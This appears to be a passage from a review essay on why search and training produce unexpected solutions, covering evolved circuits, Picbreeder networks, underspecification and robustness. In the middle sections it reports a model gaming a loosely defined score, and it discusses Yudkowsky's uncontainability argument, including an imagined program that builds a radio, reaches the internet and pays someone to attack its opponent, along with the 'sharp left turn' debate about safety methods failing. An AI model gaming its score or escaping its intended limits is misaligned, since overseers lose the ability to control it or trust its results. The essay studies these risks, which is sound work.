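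So two networks can agree on every output yet work quite differently, and how a search reached a solution can affect the solution's structure. The comparison used small networks that each draw one picture, so it is weak evidence about large models. Zhong and colleagues' networks also support a cautious view, since many of them added perfectly with neither clean circles nor a recognisable clock or pizza algorithm.

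### Knowledge, and what gets reported

Language models have an advantage over genetic algorithms because they are trained on work from many fields. If this breadth of knowledge explains their unusual solutions, the solutions should combine ideas that are each known but that few people know together, and an expert told which ideas to combine should be able to work out the rest. The unit distance disproof fits this well if Gowers is right that a short series of hints would have been enough. The explanation also predicts that a system with less knowledge would fail however widely it searched.

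Lin and colleagues' test on published theorems showed that exploration still helps when knowledge stays fixed. Knowledge probably determines which strategies a model can carry out, and a wider search makes it more likely to try the right one.

Selective reporting is a rival explanation for why strange solutions seem common, but it does not explain how any of them arose. If it is correct, complete records should contain mostly ordinary results. AlphaEvolve's record is consistent with this, since on most problems it did not improve on what people already had, and not all of its improvements were strange. Complete records can also test the claim about exploration. Lehman and Stanley did 40 maze runs per method and counted every failure, so they could compare a search that spread out with one that did not.

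## What a strange solution shows about behaviour in new conditions

The cases show no simple link between solving a task strangely and behaving strangely elsewhere, though people often expect one. The addition network was strange and generalised well, the pneumonia detector looked ordinary and did worse in a new hospital system, and the oscillator that Whitley and colleagues evolved was both strange and fragile.

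A solution's strangeness is evidence that it is fragile only if fragile solutions look strange more often than robust ones do. For example, if 30% of fragile solutions and 20% of robust ones look strange, then seeing that a solution is strange should raise an initial 50% estimate that it is fragile to 60%. Nobody seems to have measured these percentages for any kind of system.

### Strategies that people do not foresee

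Writers on AI safety use surprising solutions in a more careful argument about what people can predict. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, calls a system uncontainable if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice within the game, because the novice can't imagine everything it might play, but it is containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't tip the board over.

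A system is usually unpredictable because it is more skilled than the people trying to predict it. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue could play chess at least as well as it does. But even a system less competent than people can be unpredictable if it searches a part of the space of possible solutions that they handle badly. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms can be seen this way.

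The argument depends on *rich* domains, which have too many irregular possibilities for people to search and no known rules that exclude surprises. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because people can learn to play it perfectly, but the computer that plays it is a physical object in a much richer world. Yudkowsky imagines a program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. Most of this is fanciful, but Layzell's circuits did turn transistors into radio receivers, even though he had guarded against mains hum.

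An unforeseen strategy can still have a foreseeable result. The chess novice can't predict the program's moves but can safely predict who will win. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, people in the 11th century would not know the facts that make an air conditioner work, so they would not recognise a sketch of one as a way to cool a house, even though the device would cool it.

The argument gives a reason to distrust the list of conditions in which people test a strange solution, though it does not imply that the solution will fail in new ones. People who could not foresee the strategy may not foresee what it depends on. For example, few engineers would think to test an oscillator by unplugging a soldering iron on the next bench.

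### Whether evolution is evidence about trained networks

Evolution produced the radio, but developers train most AI systems by gradient descent. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the two processes differ too much for anyone to forecast AI progress from evolution. The *sharp left turn* is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities improve suddenly and the methods for keeping it safe stop working. The prediction draws on human history. Natural selection built brains very slowly, and people then used them to advance far faster than selection could.

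Pope attributes that leap to people beginning to pass on what they learned. In most species, what an animal learns dies with it. If a brain makes two changes a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion changes for each small step of selection. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers do not run billions of training steps, delete the result and keep one small adjustment, so they have no comparable loss to recover. Pope compares evolution to a car maker whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn almost nothing about their own cars from this.

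Pope and Nora Belrose also rejected the analogy in their essay "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Another reply, *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, objects that methods for shaping the behaviour of weaker systems will not keep smarter ones under control. That objection is about distribution shift and does not depend on the analogy with evolution. Other critics think Pope's standard is too strict, because knowing exactly why something happened once does not make it irrelevant to other cases, and the same rule would exclude most arguments from past cases.

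Pope's demand for a shared mechanism is still a useful test of analogies from evolved systems. The tone circuit went wrong in the heat because it kept time by a physical process in the chip. A language model's answers don't depend on such a process, so the circuit's trouble with heat is no evidence about language models. Sims's falling towers are more relevant, because reinforcement learning can also exploit a loosely defined score, as the kernel-writing model did. That lesson carries over to trained models, although evidence from those models now makes the analogy unnecessary.

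### Pictures bred by people

Some critics of comparing training with natural selection prefer to compare it with selective breeding, in which somebody decides what to reward. The Picbreeder networks that Kumar and colleagues studied allow a direct comparison of bred and trained networks.

A visitor to Picbreeder saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The software then mutated the small networks that generated the chosen pictures, combined them if there were several, and displayed the offspring. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from. Nobody set an overall goal. The networks started very small and occasionally gained a neuron or a connection.

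Each network takes the position of a point, given by its coordinates x and y and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running it for every point draws the picture, so the picture shows everything the network does within the frame. Researchers can draw the output of each neuron in the same way. Some kinds of neuron make symmetry easy. One that computes

2e^(−x²) − 1

gives about 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Any pattern that depends on x only through this neuron is therefore the same on the left and the right.

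Kumar and colleagues studied three bred networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Gradient descent had failed in all three attempts on the skull network's original wiring, so they rewrote each network as a conventional layered one that performs exactly the same calculation. They then replaced the weights with random ones and used gradient descent to match the original picture at 65,536 points. After 100,000 steps, the new pictures looked the same as the originals.

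In the bred skull network, symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, while in the trained copy the two halves match only in the final layer. The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture.

| Picture | Changing one weight in the bred network | Changing one weight in the trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | Can open the mouth or make one eye wink | Distorts the skull and almost always breaks its symmetry |
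| Butterfly | Changes both wings together | Often breaks the symmetry |
| Apple | Can swing the stem without changing the apple | Tends to change several parts at once, such as the apple's size and its stem |

The researchers call the trained networks *fractured*, because separate parts encode what should be a single fact, such as the symmetry of a face, and *entangled*, because features that should vary independently affect one another. The bred networks come close to the opposite, a *unified factored representation*. When the researchers changed groups of weights in random directions, the bred network's skull image still varied sensibly and the trained network's did not, so the difference is not an artifact of looking at single weights.

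Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery matters. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull, and later features built on that symmetry, whereas the network trained by gradient descent was fitted to the finished picture from the start. They expect evolution to have similar trouble when it is given one fixed target. In an earlier experiment they cite, Picbreeder's algorithm was run without human guidance to reproduce Picbreeder images, and it produced larger networks than the visitors had bred. Thompson's genetic algorithm also had a fixed target, so the neatness of the bred skull is no reason to expect a neat tone circuit. Having a fixed target may matter more than whether the method is evolution or gradient descent.

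The researchers suspect that large language models are fractured too. GPT-3 counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things in all three trials, but it counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals every time. GPT-4 got such sums right. It may have learned one general method of adding, or its training may have covered more cases, and we can't tell which from its right answers alone.

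### Tests of the fracture claim

The comparison used tiny networks and tested changes to their weights, not new inputs. The network trained to draw the skull gives the right colour wherever anyone checks it, and its disorder causes trouble only when someone alters the network or trains it further. Human selection also limits the comparison, because people had bred from pictures whose offspring varied in interesting ways, so it is not surprising that the variations made sense to people.

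*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder using vision-language models, which process both images and text, to choose the parents. In a skull bred this way, most weight changes altered the image fairly smoothly and left it recognisable as a skull, but none neatly opened a mouth or an eye. The skull was less fractured than the gradient-trained one but less neatly organised than the one people had bred. Human selectors may therefore not be essential, though one skull is weak evidence, and the models were trained on images and text made by people.

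Gradient descent can also do better than it did in the original comparison. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks, removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, and retrained what was left. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343 and became visibly more symmetrical inside. They scored each network by the share of its weights that they could alter slightly while a vision-language model still recognised the picture. Three standard pruning methods scored zero. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture. But a weight also passes this test if changing it does almost nothing, so a high score does not prove that a network is well organised.

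In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network that learned to compress the first one's internal activity, and trained the first to be easy to compress. This made the inside of a butterfly network more regular. They also tried the method on division modulo 97, one of the tasks on which networks grok, and the median network reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the steps needed with weight decay alone. This connects internal regularity to generalisation more directly than the pictures do. However, the networks trained with weight decay alone also generalised eventually, so the method only sped up generalisation.

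Fracture should do the most damage when a network is trained further. Networks often lose old knowledge when they learn something new, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) trained skull networks to open and close the mouth over 30 cycles, using only the part of the picture around the mouth. The bred network kept the rest of the face intact, while the face produced by the trained copy gradually broke up.

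The bred skull network seemed to have an advantage because its own weights had produced the open-mouthed target pictures. Lehman and Stanley therefore used an image-editing model to make new targets, one with a different open mouth and another with a smaller nose. The bred network still forgot less, though not every target they tried worked equally well. Adding spare neurons to the bred network made it forget more.

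But when the new picture had an X painted on one side of the skull, the bred network forgot badly too. In a simpler test, the researchers built a network by hand to compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which works for every x and makes the symmetry explicit. It remembered well when they retrained it on gentler slopes in small steps, but had no advantage when they switched to a saw-tooth pattern. Good organisation protected these networks only against changes that suited it. Lehman and Stanley also wrote the original comparison and the paper on compression, so more tests by other groups would help.

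### Equal scores and different behaviour

The skull networks' outputs matched across the whole picture. In most practical tasks, people can compare systems only on a sample of cases, so more differences can go unnoticed. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many solutions that do equally well on held-back data from the same source as the training data.

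One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

r = β − 1/D,

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. With β = 0.75 and D = 2, r is 0.25 a day. With β = 0.35 and D = 10, it is also 0.25. Both versions fit the early case counts equally well, but they predict very different peaks. With the two-day illness, about 6% of the population is infected at the worst moment, and with the ten-day illness about 36%. A program that fits β and D by gradient descent may return either pair, depending on its starting guess.

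Image classifiers can differ in a similar way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used in training, and tested them on ordinary and altered photographs.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation among the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
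| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The alterations hurt all the networks, as the low averages show, but the standard deviations show how much chance mattered. The networks' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and their scores on ordinary images did not reliably predict which would do best on pixelated ones. Larger networks that had first trained on a much bigger collection averaged 55.5% on pixelated images and varied less there than the ResNet-50s, but they varied more on images with altered contrast.

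Underspecification is a different fault from the one in the pneumonia data, where the hospital markings helped predict the labels, so training favoured any network that used them. In an underspecified task, the data favour neither the intended solution nor the alternatives, and details such as the random starting weights determine which one the network learns.

The problem also affected a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The versions differed more in accuracy on images from a camera type they had not trained on than on the ordinary test set. Two of them gave about equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the fifth.

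A hospital could not have relied on the ordinary test score to choose among the ten versions. How each solution looked would not have helped either, since all ten had the same design and had learned from the same images.

### Mussels and circuits

Organisms have to cope with conditions that change after selection. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that natural evolution produces a robustness to unforeseen change that machine learning largely lacks. They focus on *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people can't assign probabilities because they don't know what might happen. Zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. Although they had not evolved there, they spread quickly, outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes.

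Lehman and colleagues attribute such robustness to four features of evolution. Lineages have to persist through long and eventful periods. Evolution keeps producing many different ways to survive, which act as separate bets on the future. Each species also changes the conditions for others, so new tests keep appearing. Finally, evolution can alter any part of an organism, including how it learns. Machine learning developers more often gather the situations they can anticipate, train one system on them and release it into a world that keeps changing.

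This account fits the fragile circuits better than it might seem to. Thompson's genetic algorithm worked with a population of closely related circuits, two input tones and genetic strings of a fixed length, and nothing else on the chip evolved in response. The finished circuit worked across the range of temperatures present during the run, but living things have faced far more variation.

The evidence for nature's advantage is weaker than the mussels make it seem. Invasive species are a selected sample, because people notice the species that spread in a new place, not the ones that die on arrival. Evolution also produces robust organisms by discarding those that fail, and that would be an unacceptable way to test a medical system on patients.

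### What did predict how solutions generalised

In these cases, the variety of conditions during selection was a better guide to how a solution would behave in new conditions than the look of the solution. The antenna team, for example, added random errors during evolution. But variety helps only if it separates what people want from what happens to come with it. Combining two hospital systems gave the pneumonia networks more varied X-rays, but it also gave them a misleading cue, the system each X-ray came from, which was useless once both systems had the same rate of pneumonia. Even a lot of variety may miss the differences that matter, as it did in KataGo's training on rings of stones.

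Checks that did not share the assumptions of the selection process predicted failures. Measurements with an oscilloscope predicted the evolved radio's failure, but tests on held-back X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training images could not predict the pneumonia networks' failures. A poor player trained only to beat KataGo revealed more about KataGo's weakness than years of ordinary games. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing a system directly for each property its use requires, unless the ordinary test already guarantees that property.

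Knowing how a solution works can help predict its behaviour in untested conditions. The addition network's identities and Ellenberg and colleagues' proof both support such predictions. Partial knowledge also helps. Knowing only that the tone circuit relied on some physical process is enough to expect trouble on a much hotter chip. Even partial knowledge is scarce for large networks, so their users rely more on varied training and independent checks.
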